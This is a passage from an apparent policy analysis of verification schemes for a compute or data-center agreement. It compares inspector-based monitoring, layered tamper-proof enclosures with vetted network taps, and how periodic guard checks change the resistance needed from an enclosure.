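This design replaces much of the trust in sealed hardware with trust in people and procedures. Inspectors have to watch the cabling, the perimeter and everyone who touches the equipment, and sensors have to detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals. States may refuse to allow this monitoring in their most sensitive data centers. Cankaya also describes the draft's threat model as under-developed.

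Baker and colleagues' proposal is between the two. They want tamper-proof server enclosures, network taps that both sides have vetted, and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. If so, the agreement could survive a weak enclosure, as long as the same attack didn't also defeat the other layers.

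Resistance grades could be more reliable when the enclosure is not the only safeguard. If guards check the device every few hours, the enclosure only has to delay an intruder until the next check, and a laboratory can test this directly by giving skilled attackers an installed device and timing them. An enclosure with no other protection has to withstand years of attack, which a laboratory can only estimate by extrapolating from shorter tests.
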